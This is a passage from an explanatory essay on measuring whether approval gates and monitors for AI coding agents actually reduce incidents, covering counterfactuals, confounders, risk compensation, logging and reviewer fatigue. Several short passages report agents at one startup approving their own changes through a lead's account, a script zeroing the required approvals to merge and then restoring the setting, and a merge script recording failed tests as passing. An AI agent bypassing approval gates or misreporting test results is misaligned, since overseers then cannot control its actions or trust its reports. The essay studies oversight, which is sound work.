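# Evaluating oversight of AI agents in deployment when people, agents and workloads adapt to it

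## Why a fall in incidents does not show that oversight worked

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that takes a goal from a person, works out steps towards it and carries them out with tools. It may edit files, run commands, change a database or send messages. Agents sometimes do the wrong thing, which can be expensive, so organisations that use them add checks, such as requiring a person to approve certain actions or having a second program watch for trouble. *The Oversight Fallacy*, by Passi and Singh, describes oversight as supervising agents so that people can recognise and deal with the agents' failures. Evaluating oversight means finding out what difference a particular check made.

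Suppose a team of a dozen software engineers lets coding agents write changes and deploy them to the live product. Over eight weeks, the team records 24 incidents, meaning agent actions that somebody had to undo or repair. The team then adds an approval gate, which makes an agent wait for an engineer's approval before it deploys code or touches the production database. Over the next eight weeks, the team records 9 incidents. The gate may have prevented 15 incidents, but the count could also have fallen from 24 to 9 if the gate had done nothing.

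### What the team is comparing

The gate is an *oversight intervention*, a change in how people or programs check, approve, restrict or monitor what agents do. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software that surrounds the model in an agent, describes three common designs. An agent can pause for approval before each consequential action, act first and have a person inspect the result before anything becomes final, or run on its own until a warning sign, such as an irreversible operation, makes it stop and ask. The team chose the first design and applied it only to actions on the live product.

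*Operators* are the people who assign work to agents, supervise them or review their actions. In this team, all twelve engineers are operators, and one engineer often does all three jobs for the same task. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that agents ask their own users for approval, which makes it harder to separate using an agent from overseeing it. Operators also oversee agents when there is no gate. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found developers setting limits in advance, planning jointly with the agent, watching it work and reviewing its output. So the engineers were already overseeing agents in the eight weeks before the gate, and the team can at best measure what the gate added.

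*Workload* is the number, kind and difficulty of the tasks that operators give to agents. Even a simple comparison of incident counts has to account for it. If the agents did 400 tasks in the first eight weeks and had 24 incidents, then did 150 tasks in the second eight weeks and had 9, the incident rate was 6 per cent in both periods.

The team needs to know the *counterfactual*, which is the number of incidents the same team would have had in the same second eight weeks without the gate. Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022) explain the idea with an umbrella in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*. Saying that an umbrella kept you dry means that you would have got wet without it, or at least would have been more likely to. Nobody can both take the umbrella and leave it at home on the same walk, so nobody can observe both outcomes.

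A little notation makes the gap visible. Let $Y_1(0)$ be the incidents in the first eight weeks, $Y_2(1)$ the incidents in the second eight weeks with the gate, and $Y_2(0)$ the incidents in those same later weeks had there been no gate. Then

$$Y_2(1)-Y_1(0)=\big[Y_2(1)-Y_2(0)\big]+\big[Y_2(0)-Y_1(0)\big]$$

The change the team saw, 9 − 24 = −15 incidents, is the sum of the gate's effect and the change that would have happened without it. The team can work out only the sum from its data. If there would have been 24 incidents without the gate, it prevented 15. If there would have been 10, it prevented one, and if there would have been 6, it added three.

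### Four explanations for the fall

The obvious explanation for a fall in incidents is that the approval gate stopped bad actions, and gates can do this. For example, an engineer may notice that a database table an agent proposes to delete is still in use, and reject the deletion. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a three-person engineering team at a London fintech startup that required approval from an account other than the author's before a change could enter the main codebase. While reviewing a change built by an agent, one of the engineers found a test that failed in three of five local runs, although the automated checks had passed. The fix was made before the merge.

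If a gate works by refusing actions, it should produce refusals that a team can count. At the startup, reviewers requested revisions to 18 of 344 merged changes once the rule applied to everyone, compared with 12 of 442 before. These counts cover only merged changes, so they miss any that reviewers rejected permanently. A refusal doesn't always prevent an incident, since some refused actions would have done no harm. An approval doesn't show that a person reviewed the change, either. After enforcement became continuous, there were 263 merges into the main codebase, excluding those by an automated dependency updater. For 71 of them, the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account. Manji, the technical lead, kept no record of which of those decisions a person had made. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) concludes that an agent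 whose approvals are a formality has more autonomy in practice than the policy states.

Incidents can also fall because people or agents changed their behaviour in response to the gate. The engineers get tired of waiting for each other, so they cut work into smaller tasks and keep agents away from the production database unless a job needs it. Incidents would then drop even though reviewers might refuse nothing. In *co-adaptation*, operators and agents change in response to each other as well as to the intervention, often with a shift in workload.

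People and agents can also adapt in ways that weaken the gate. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who face repeated prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. At Manji's startup, the agents' routines changed too. One script submitted approvals automatically once every check had passed. On 29 September 2026, another script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the setting ten seconds later.

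Incidents may also fall because something else changed at the same time. In the second week of the gate, the company that supplies the model might replace it with one that makes fewer mistakes, or the team might finish a risky database migration and move on to routine interface work. Operators' habits also drift for reasons unrelated to the gate. One participant in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, had grown more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), summarising measurements by the AI company Anthropic, reports that experienced users let more actions through automatically but also interrupt agents more often.

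At Manji's startup, enforcement of the rule, the practice of merging changes one at a time, the automated tests, the mix of work and the use of agents all shifted within the same weeks. Merges rose from 45.4 to 128.8 a week, and the median time from opening a change to merging it rose from 1.0 to 21.7 hours. Manji attributes neither increase to the gate, which seems right.

Incidents can be expected to fall after a team adds a gate, even if the gate does nothing, because teams tend to add checks after something has gone wrong. Amazon, for example, introduced mandatory peer review for production access after a disruption to one of its cloud services in December 2025, which it blames on misconfigured access controls and not on AI. An unusually bad stretch is partly bad luck, which doesn't usually repeat itself, so a more ordinary stretch tends to follow whatever anyone does. Statisticians call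 this regression to the mean. *Evaluating the impact of healthcare interventions using routine data* gives a medical example: older people used hospitals less after they joined a care-coordination service, but some may have joined just after a health crisis that was going to pass anyway. If the imaginary team normally has about 12 incidents in eight weeks, its 24 were a bad run, and regression to the mean can explain most of the fall.

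Finally, the way incidents are counted may have changed. Before the gate was introduced, the team opened an incident ticket for every agent mistake that somebody had to repair. Afterwards, if an engineer had approved the action, the team filed the mistake as human error and no longer counted it as an agent incident. *Evaluation of a clinical decision support tool for osteoporosis disease management* uses the standard name for this threat, "instrumentation", which means a change in the method of measurement during the study.

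The number of AI incidents can depend heavily on how incidents are classified. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week. The report also said that an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a longer pattern of incidents, until someone deleted the reference. Amazon disputes the coverage and denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. It says that one of the incidents involved an AI tool, because an engineer followed the tool's bad advice, and that none involved AI-written code. By Amazon's account, then, the week had one AI incident if the category includes any involvement of an AI tool, and none if it includes only AI-written code. The deleted wording might have supported a higher count.

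Software can corrupt a count too. On 1 October 2026, a merge script at Manji's startup recorded four changes as passing their tests. Three had failed, and no test of the fourth had started before it was merged.

### Confounders and mediators

A new model or an easier batch of tasks that arrives at the same time as the gate is a *confounder*, which is something that affects the outcome and coincides with the intervention but that the intervention did not cause. A *mediator* is something the intervention changes that in turn affects the outcome, such as the smaller tasks engineers write because they dislike waiting for approval.

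Textbooks often define a confounder more narrowly. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* (Schuler, Coffman and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a common cause of the intervention and the outcome. Growing alarm about agents fits this definition if it leads the team to add the gate and would have made everyone more careful anyway. A model update in the same fortnight did not cause the team to add the gate, so it seems not to fit. It still spoils the comparison, because the calendar determines both which weeks have the gate and which have the new model. Igelström and colleagues call this kind of connection between the gate and incidents, which does not run through anything the gate did, a "back-door path".

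It is easy to use "confounded" for any change that makes a before-and-after comparison hard to read. Strictly, the word covers only changes that the intervention did not cause. Adaptation that the gate brings about is part of the gate's effect. If engineers write smaller tasks because of the gate, and smaller tasks go wrong less often, then the gate deserves credit for those avoided incidents as much as for a refused deletion. (Whether the team also wants a separate figure for the refusals alone depends on which effect it has set out to measure.)

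The right analysis depends on why the tasks shrank. Suppose an analyst controls for task size by comparing small tasks before the gate with small tasks after it. If tasks shrank because the team had reached the easy items on its product plan, this is a sensible correction. If they shrank because of the gate, the correction hides a real benefit of the gate. The data could be identical in both cases. Schuler and colleagues stress that researchers generally cannot tell from statistical analysis which role a variable plays, so they have to decide beforehand from what they know of the setting. Here, that means asking the engineers why they started writing smaller tasks, preferably soon enough that they still remember.

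Operator learning is hard to classify because it may or may not be an effect of the gate. Suppose that by the end of the second eight weeks the engineers have become much better at spotting a dangerous database command. If they would have learned this anyway from another two months of working with agents, the improvement is part of the counterfactual and should not be credited to the gate. If they learned it because the gate made them stop and read every such command, the learning is a mediator and the improvement counts as part of the gate's effect.

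In practice, the gate will often cause only some of the engineers' learning. It may have taught them sooner what they would have learned by autumn anyway, in which case it deserves credit for the early weeks and steadily less after that. An engineer may also learn how dangerous these commands are, become more careful, and ask for a gate for that reason. The learning then caused both the gate and part of the fall in incidents, which makes it a confounder even on the textbook definition. The same reasoning applies to loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues argue that extended use of AI systems wears down the abilities that oversight depends on. If the engineers' judgement would have declined just as much without the gate, the decline should not count against the gate.

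A change in how incidents are counted changes the recorded number without changing the incidents themselves, even when the gate caused the change, so it is neither a confounder nor a mediator.

### Why deployment is harder than a laboratory test

People who evaluate social programmes have faced these problems for decades. In *Reforms as Experiments*, Campbell (1969) urged governments to test reforms experimentally and to keep or discard them according to how well they appeared to work. This is fairly easy to do with agents in a laboratory. Passi and Singh describe a computational biology lab whose researchers build repeatable tasks, run agents on them under conditions fixed in advance, and rerun them across versions. With such a set-up, one could give the same 500 tasks to the same version of an agent, once with a gate and once without, but a live deployment allows very little of this.

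The before-and-after comparison has few units. Manji's study covers three people and one code repository, with two weeks of continuous enforcement. The imaginary team has twelve engineers, but they share a codebase and talk at lunch, so for many purposes they are closer to one unit than to twelve.

Evaluations of oversight also usually lack a control group. *How to study improvement interventions*, an overview for health care, warns that a before-and-after study without controls cannot separate an intervention's effect from change that was already under way. It adds that suitable controls are hard to find, and that researchers often settle for matching on superficial features such as size. A control team in the same company may have different agents and tasks. It may also hear about the gate and become more careful, which would make the gate look less useful than it is.

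The agents also keep changing. A laboratory can keep a model version fixed, but a working team switches to a better model when one comes out, and rewrites its agents' instructions more often than that. Manji counts 45 standing corrections that the startup wrote for its agents between 21 September and 8 October 2026, the same weeks in which the gate came into force. Collecting data over a longer period before the gate would help rule out chance, but it would mean comparing today's agents with ones that nobody uses any more.

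Few researchers have tried to track all this over time. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a review of agents that run computer networks and IT systems, found no study that mainly tracked how people work with an operational agent over a long period. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that teams audit how effective their human gates are, but lists no strong evidence for this.

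The person best placed to study an oversight mechanism is often the one who designed it. Manji's paper discloses that its author directed the agents, could change the gate's settings, chose which incidents to record, and managed the two engineers who answered the survey. The designer knows what the gate should catch and has to decide which events count as incidents. The designer has probably also just become worried about agents, and worried people take more care with or without a gate. Ghadamian's *Pre-Governance in Production* similarly ruled out causal attribution because the rules and the lone operator's behaviour had changed together.

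## Deciding which effect to measure

The team could measure either of two effects of its approval gate. The first is the change in the number of incidents once engineers and agents have reacted to the gate, including any extra work they take on and any shortcuts they find. The second is the change there would be if the same engineers kept giving the same tasks to the same agents. These effects can differ greatly, and one can be a reduction while the other is an increase. The team should choose which to measure before it sees the results, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose the more flattering one.

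### Total and direct effects

Let $g$ be 1 when the gate is on and 0 when it is off. Let $B(g)$ be the behaviour of operators, agents and workload that arises under gate status $g$, and let $Y(g,b)$ be the number of incidents in a week with gate status $g$ and behaviour $b$. The *total effect* of the gate is

$$E[Y(1,B(1)) - Y(0,B(0))]$$

where $E$ means the average over good and bad luck. Behaviour settles wherever each gate status takes it. Once the gate is on, the incidents the team records are $Y(1,B(1))$, and $Y(0,B(0))$ is the counterfactual.

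The *direct effect* is

$$E[Y(1,b) - Y(0,b)]$$

with the same behaviour $b$ in both terms. Somebody has to choose $b$. The usual choice is $B(0)$, the way people would have worked without the gate, but any other choice is allowed and will usually give a different answer.

It is fairly clear what it means to switch on a rule engine that blocks commands automatically while holding behaviour fixed. This is harder to define for an approval gate, because a person gives the approvals, and how carefully they review is itself operator behaviour. Without a gate there are no approvals, so $B(0)$ does not define this level of care. The gate's direct effect therefore has little meaning until the analyst specifies what $b$ contains, including a level of care, perhaps the care engineers take in their first few days as reviewers.

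### A worked example

Suppose a company's agents attempt 200 risky actions (the kind a gate would cover) a week. Five per cent are harmful, so there are 10 incidents a week. Then a model update halves the harmful share to 2.5 per cent, and in the same month the company adds a gate that stops 60 per cent of harmful actions. Operators trust the gate and delegate more, so the agents now attempt 400 risky actions a week. This results in 400 × 0.025 × 0.4 = 4 incidents a week.

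| Situation | Risky actions a week | Harmful share | Share of harmful actions stopped | Incidents a week | Incidents per 100 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 200 | 5% | 0% | 10 | 5 |
| Update only | 200 | 2.5% | 0% | 5 | 2.5 |
| Update and gate, same delegation | 200 | 2.5% | 60% | 2 | 1 |
| Update and gate, more delegation | 400 | 2.5% | 60% | 4 | 1 |

The naive before-and-after change is −6 incidents. The update accounts for −5 of that, because incidents would have fallen from 10 to 5 without the gate. With delegation held at 200, the gate reduces incidents from 5 to 2, a direct effect of −3. The extra delegation adds 2 incidents. Since operators delegated more because of the gate, those 2 incidents are part of its total effect, which is −3 + 2 = −1.

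The gate blocks six harmful actions a week, but this overstates how many incidents it prevents. With the gate, the agents attempt 400 actions a week, of which 10 are harmful. Without it, they would have attempted only 200, of which 5 would have been harmful, so half of the harmful actions are attempted only because the gate is there. Six is the correct size of the direct effect if $b$ is set at 400 actions. The company could easily mistake it for the number of incidents prevented, because the gate's log accurately records six blocked actions a week and the before-and-after change happens to be −6 as well.

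The total effect can therefore be split in two ways:

$$-1 = (-3) + 2 = (-6) + 5$$

The first split measures the gate's effect at the old level of delegation, then adds the effect of the extra delegation with the gate in place. The second measures the gate's effect at the new level, then adds the effect the extra delegation would have had without the gate. Both are correct, so anyone reporting a direct effect should state which level of delegation they used.

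All of this assumes that the gate caused the whole increase in delegation, but operators may also delegate more because the model has improved. If they would have delegated 300 actions without the gate, there would have been 7.5 incidents, and the gate's total effect is −3.5 incidents. If they would have delegated the full 400, it is −6. The company can't distinguish these cases using incident counts alone, so it also needs to record how much operators delegate and why.

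The gate looks much more effective when measured by incidents per action than by total incidents. It cuts the rate from 2.5 to 1 per hundred actions, or by 60 per cent, but cuts the total only from 5 to 4, or by 20 per cent. The rate is also the same in the last two rows of the table, so anyone who watched only the rate would not notice that delegation had doubled. The choice of measure depends on what the extra actions are worth. If they are work the company wanted done, it gets twice as much done with one fewer incident, which favours the rate. If one incident can destroy customer records, the company probably cares more about the number of incidents in a year. The rate can also fall without any gain in safety when engineers split a job into smaller pieces to get it approved, because this increases the number of actions.

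In this example the gate stops reducing incidents when delegation reaches 500 actions a week, since 500 × 0.025 × 0.4 = 5. More generally, a gate that stops a share $s$ of harmful actions breaks even when operators delegate $1/(1-s)$ times as much as they would have without it. For $s$ = 60 per cent that is 2.5 times as much, and for 90 per cent it is ten times. (This assumes that the extra actions are no riskier than the old ones. Operators who trust a gate may well hand over harder tasks too, and then it breaks even sooner.)

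### Which decisions need which effect

A company deciding whether to introduce a gate needs the total effect, because people's reactions to the gate will also affect the company's results. An engineer who maintains the gate mostly needs the direct effect. If incidents rise from 2 to 4 because delegation has doubled, the gate is working as well as before, and tightening its rules would address the wrong problem. The direct effect is also the right basis for choosing between two versions of a rule engine, which the engineer can run on the same recorded tasks.

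A manager considering a cap on delegation needs both numbers. A cap at 200 actions would save the difference between −3 and −1, but it would mean giving up 200 actions' worth of work a week.

Removing a gate can initially increase incidents by more than adding it reduced them. Suppose the company learns that the total effect is only −1, decides that preventing one incident a week isn't worth the delay, and switches the gate off. If operators keep delegating 400 actions out of habit, incidents rise from 4 to 10. They fall to 5 only if delegation returns to 200. The immediate effect of removal is the direct effect at the current workload with its sign reversed, and it may last for some time.

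### Why adjusting for later behaviour goes wrong

Delegation is a mediator here, so estimating the direct effect by comparing only weeks or teams with the same amount of delegation leaves out part of the total effect. Controlling for task size does the same when the gate has made tasks smaller. *Overadjustment bias and unnecessary adjustment in epidemiologic studies* (2009) calls this mistake overadjustment bias.

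The adjusted figure can also be wrong about the direct effect, even if the company assigned gates to teams at random. Suppose the gate stops nothing, and half the teams in each group are careful and half are careless, but nobody has recorded which are which. Without the gate, each careful team delegates 200 actions, of which 1 per cent cause incidents, and each careless team delegates 400, of which 3 per cent do. That makes 2 incidents for a careful team and 12 for a careless one, an average of 7. With the gate, careful teams feel reassured and also delegate 400 actions, so they have 4 incidents each. Careless teams still delegate 400 and have 12 incidents each, so the average is 8.

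A plain comparison of the two groups correctly gives the total effect, +1 incident per team. Suppose an analyst instead "controls for delegation" by comparing only teams that delegated 400 actions. These teams average 8 incidents with the gate and 12 without it, so the gate appears to prevent 4 incidents per team, although its direct effect is zero and its total effect is harmful. Without the gate, only careless teams delegated that much, while with the gate careful teams did too. The adjustment therefore undid the randomisation, which had made the two groups alike.

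Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, explain the same mechanism with a civics class meant to raise voter turnout. If researchers control for pupils' interest in politics after the class, they compare pupils who stayed uninterested despite taking it with pupils who were uninterested and never took it. The first group has a higher proportion of pupils who are unlikely to vote under any circumstances, so a class that worked can appear to lower turnout. The bias can go in either direction and be of any size, and a larger sample does not remove it. Of 75 experimental articles in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014, 35 conditioned on a variable that the treatment could have affected, and nine of those had themselves shown that it did.

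Adjusting for things measured before the gate arrived is much safer than adjusting for things measured afterwards. For instance, a company can compare teams that delegated similar amounts of work in the month before. But if measuring means asking people questions, the questions themselves may change how people respond to the treatment, a risk that Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025) analyse in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*. An engineer who has just filled in a questionnaire about trusting agents may treat the new gate differently. Existing activity logs avoid this problem. To estimate a direct effect, the company would do better to control delegation by design, for example by randomly assigning workloads as well as gates.

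An analyst can make the same mistake without a statistical model, simply by choosing which records to study. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, criticise road-safety research for this. Much of it uses police accident reports, which contain only people who crashed. These reports can show whether a seat belt helps in a crash but not whether belted drivers crash more or less often, and the effect on deaths depends on both. Similarly, a team that studies only the harmful actions that reached its gate can find that the gate stopped 60 per cent of them and still not know whether there would have been as many without the gate.

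### How much safety people give back

Researchers have argued for fifty years about how far drivers offset the benefits of safer cars. In the late 1960s the United States made several safety features compulsory. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) lists seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windscreens, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman compared actual deaths with an estimate of what they would have been without the rules, and concluded that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate". Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians and motorcyclists died. His tentative explanation was that drivers who were less likely to die in a crash drove more "intensely". Economists call this the Peltzman effect. The more general term is *risk compensation*, which means taking more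 risk because a protective measure has made the risk seem smaller. In the worked example, operators would delegate 500 actions if the offset were as complete as Peltzman estimated.

Peltzman no longer defends the study's statistics. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, by Peltzman and Strong, he calls the study "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. He maintains that his critics accept the basic theory and dispute only the size of the response in particular cases.

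Later studies mostly point to a small response. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting, but the devices' engineering benefits appeared to "swamp" it. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, found that belt use reduces deaths, though by less than the official estimate, and found no significant support for compensating behaviour. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, extended that work to 2019 and estimated that laws letting police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduce deaths among vehicle occupants by 5 to 9 per cent. If belted drivers had become reckless, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists should have risen. They did not rise in the main analyses, although a few alternative analyses, including some that gave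 populous states more weight, showed increases. Some compensation remains possible, but a full offset looks very unlikely.

Maheshri and Winston think behaviour matters more than this. They compare the 40 to 60 per cent reductions in deaths typical of crash tests and crash records with the 0 to 9 per cent found in studies of whole populations, and argue that the larger figures are inflated because they ignore behaviour and look only at crashes. The comparison seems to be weaker evidence than they suggest, because wearing a belt and passing a belt law are different interventions. Suppose a belt cuts the wearer's risk of death by 45 per cent, and a law raises belt use from 50 to 70 per cent of drivers. If nobody drives differently and belted and unbelted drivers crash equally often, deaths fall by about 12 per cent. A large part of the gap could therefore arise without risk compensation. Evaluations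 of agents risk the same confusion when they compare the effect of reviewing an action with the effect of a policy requiring review, since operators may not follow the policy.

More recent work on cars suggests that drivers' responses also depend on the device. *Driving Assistance Systems Could Backfire*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes an analysis of sensor data from 195,743 vehicles in which different driver-assistance features changed driving in opposite directions. The overall effect on real roads still seems favourable. *AI at the Wheel* (Maheshri, Winston and Wu, 2026) estimates that these systems cut the risk of an accident of any type by 11 to 14 per cent.

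Compensation measured in a laboratory may not predict compensation in a live deployment. *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Millest, Saeed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 47 papers. In 10 of 13 laboratory experiments, people kept less distance from someone wearing a mask than from someone without one, but in 5 of 6 field experiments they kept as much distance or more. An engineer's willingness to delegate in an afternoon's simulation may predict just as poorly what the same engineer does under a deadline.

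### The first week and the sixth month

Behaviour takes time to change, so the total effect depends on when someone measures it. For week $t$ it is

$$E[Y_t(1,B_t(1)) - Y_t(0,B_t(0))]$$

In the first week operators have hardly changed how they work, so the total effect is close to the direct effect at the old workload. Suppose that in the worked example delegation stays at 200 actions in the first week, reaches 300 after two months and 400 after six, and would have stayed at 200 without the gate. The gate then prevents 3 incidents a week at first, 2 after two months and 1 after six. If reviewers have also grown tired by the sixth month, and the gate stops only 45 per cent of harmful actions, there are 5.5 incidents a week where there would have been 5 without it. A one-week trial would measure the first week's effect accurately but greatly overstate the gate's benefit over the year. The company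 should choose the period it cares about in advance, and if it is deciding whether to run the gate for a year, it should add up the effect over the whole year.

Effects can grow over time as well as shrink. Anderson and colleagues estimate that the stricter seat-belt laws reduced occupant deaths by about 4.5 per cent in the year they took effect and by about 8.1 per cent after four or more years. The first figure is not statistically significant, so the growth may partly be noise, but there is no sign that drivers gradually offset the benefit. In HIV prevention, *Understanding the Evolving Role of Voluntary Medical Male Circumcision* reports a pooled analysis of trials and cohort studies that found no risk compensation for at least two years after circumcision.

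Simulations of AI agents provide the clearest demonstration that the time allowed for responses can reverse a result. *When Better Gets Worse* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) simulates agents that repeatedly propose changes to their own policy, the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. A verifier, an automatic check that takes little computation, scores each proposal, but deploying a new policy can change the conditions it operates in. The paper therefore distinguishes three levels of improvement. "Direct" improvement holds the old conditions fixed, "actor" improvement lets the environment respond to the new policy, and "strategic" improvement also lets other agents adapt. Although the change being evaluated is a new policy rather than a new gate, direct improvement is otherwise a direct effect, and strategic improvement is close to a total effect.

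One of their experiments used Leduc poker, a very small version of the game that researchers use for testing. It had 30 starting situations, each with a set of proposed updates. The simulation let opponents adapt for either one step or eight. Among updates that the verifier had scored as improvements, on average 2.5 per cent left the agent worse off when opponents had one step to adapt, compared with 51.7 per cent when they had eight. A one-step test would therefore have missed nearly all of the updates that proved harmful after eight steps.

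These percentages shouldn't be applied to approval gates. All the experiments are simulations, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their models of response don't cover every way a deployment can change. Poker is also unusually adversarial, because an opponent gains exactly what the agent loses and so has a strong reason to find the weakness in a new policy. Engineers mostly share the goal of reducing incidents. But they also want to finish their work, and agents trained to complete tasks behave as if they do too. This is presumably why Manji's startup had a script that briefly set the number of required approvals to zero.

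Adaptation doesn't always change the decision. Wang and colleagues prove that choosing by the verifier's scores still picks the best option if that option's true lead over the runner-up is more than twice the largest error in the scores. The condition is simpler when a company only has to decide whether to have a single gate. If the gate directly prevents 3 incidents a week and operators' adaptation adds fewer than 3 a week, the company can still make the right choice about incidents even if it misjudges how much operators will adapt.

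## Recording how operators, agents and workloads change

To work out the total effect of its gate, a company has to record how much work operators delegate to agents, and why, at the time they delegate it. Engineers forget when they stopped reading every prompt, and an agent's old instructions are lost once somebody overwrites them. The company should therefore start logging operators, agents and workload well before it introduces the gate.

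### What to log

Suppose the team of twelve engineers starts logging on the day its approval gate goes live. It will have a record of every approval and refusal, but no approvals from before the gate to compare them with. The team therefore also needs measures that exist in both periods, such as how often engineers interrupt an agent, how long they spend on its output before accepting it, and how often they override it by undoing the work or doing the job themselves. Recording these for a few months before the gate goes live should show how much they vary when the rules stay the same.

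Each entry needs a date, a permanent code for the operator, and a link to the task. Approvals also need a field for who or what gave them, which the records at Manji's startup lacked.

| Area | What to log | What a shift could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Approvals and refusals | Fewer refusals: safer proposals, or reviewers who have stopped reading |
| Operators | Review time | Shorter: practice, smaller changes or less attention |
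| Operators | Interruptions and overrides | More: closer watching, worse output or fewer checks in advance |
| Operators | Auto-approval settings | Looser: trust, fatigue or a new default |
| Agents | Model and tool versions | New version: different abilities, whatever the gate does |
| Agents | Prompts, rules and stored memory | Edited: operators correcting the agent, or the agent saving lessons from refusals |
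| Workload | Task type and volume | More tasks: trust in the gate, a better model or a busy season |
| Workload | Difficulty and risk | Easier tasks: caution because of the gate, or an easy stretch of the project |

Every row has rival readings, and it usually takes a second row to choose between them. If reviews get shorter while changes stay the same size, reviewers have either become quicker or become careless. If the changes have shrunk as well, the shorter reviews may mean nothing. (Nothing in the table shows whether the approvals were right, and people may work differently because they know about the log. Both are separate problems.)

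Operators should rate a task's difficulty and risk before the agent starts, because a task that went wrong tends to look difficult afterwards. The team should also keep a short diary of events that no system records, such as a frightening incident at another company or a new manager who dislikes agents.

### Experience, and who stays

In February 2026 Anthropic published figures on how people use Claude Code, its coding agent. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, new users let the agent work without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for users who had run roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

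Anthropic has a plausible explanation for the two seemingly contradictory changes. New users who approve each step can stop the agent by refusing, so they have little need to interrupt it. Experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. Users can therefore stay equally vigilant while shifting from refusals to interruptions, and a team that logs only one of these will see vigilance appear to change even if it hasn't.

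Anthropic's text, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), suggests that the rise in auto-approval reflects "a steady accumulation of trust", but adds that Claude Code required manual approval by default. Some of the rise may therefore come from users who never wanted that setting and took time to change it.

Comparing users by tenure can also mislead because cautious users may quit. Suppose 75 of 100 new users are cautious and always auto-approve 10 per cent of their sessions, and the other 25 are trusting and always auto-approve 50 per cent. The average is 20 per cent. If only 5 cautious users and 15 trusting ones reach 750 sessions, the average among those 20 is 40 per cent, although nobody has changed. This is an extreme case, and I do not expect selection to explain the whole of Anthropic's figure, but the users who reached 750 sessions were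 certainly unusual. The data covered only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day.

Tenure also increases with calendar time, so a user's 750th session comes months after the first, probably with a newer model and perhaps with different settings. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August 2026 new sessions on several subscription plans would start in a mode where an automatic classifier, not the user, checks each action. A company whose evaluation spanned that date could record a large jump in automatic approval even if no operator had decided to change anything.

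Evaluators can address selection by following the same people over time and keeping those who leave in the log. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses 28 months of records on 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025 the company set a target of using AI to double merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the team accepts) per engineer. Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold between early 2025 and April 2026. Among the 246 developers active in both periods, they rose 2.15-fold, so turnover does not explain the increase.

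Differences between people can also distort comparisons between kinds of work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that people at 224 organisations reviewed pull requests with traceable AI use less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, which suggests that it came from a few prolific contributors rather than from how reviewers treat AI code in general.

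### Reviewer fatigue

Reviewers can become less likely to block dangerous actions within a single session. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of testers blocked it. About 17 per cent did so when the request came early in the session, compared with about 5 per cent when it came after 50 or more prompts.

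A decline is plausible, but its size is uncertain. Anthropic was arguing for its automatic classifier, and the testers worked in a test environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. Engineers guarding their own database may well do better. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, and those who got past 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

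Fatigue matters to an evaluation because the gate itself causes it. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer whose chance of catching a dangerous action after $n$ reviews is

$$r(n)=\max\big(0.2,\ 1-0.02\max(0,\ n-C)\big)$$

where $C$ is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. With $C$ = 25, the reviewer catches everything at first, then loses two percentage points with each review and levels out at 20 per cent after 65. In a simulation with 125 actions, sending all of them to this reviewer let 57 per cent of the dangerous ones through, while sending 64 per cent of them let 42 per cent through. Turan is clear that this follows from the assumed curve and that nobody fitted the curve to real people. A team could start to do so by logging, with each decision, how many prompts the reviewer had already handled that day.

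Other changes are slower. In June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and Anthropic estimated that this share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. At that pace, it would rise by about 8 points over the imaginary team's eight weeks, whether or not the team added a new gate.

### Loss of skill

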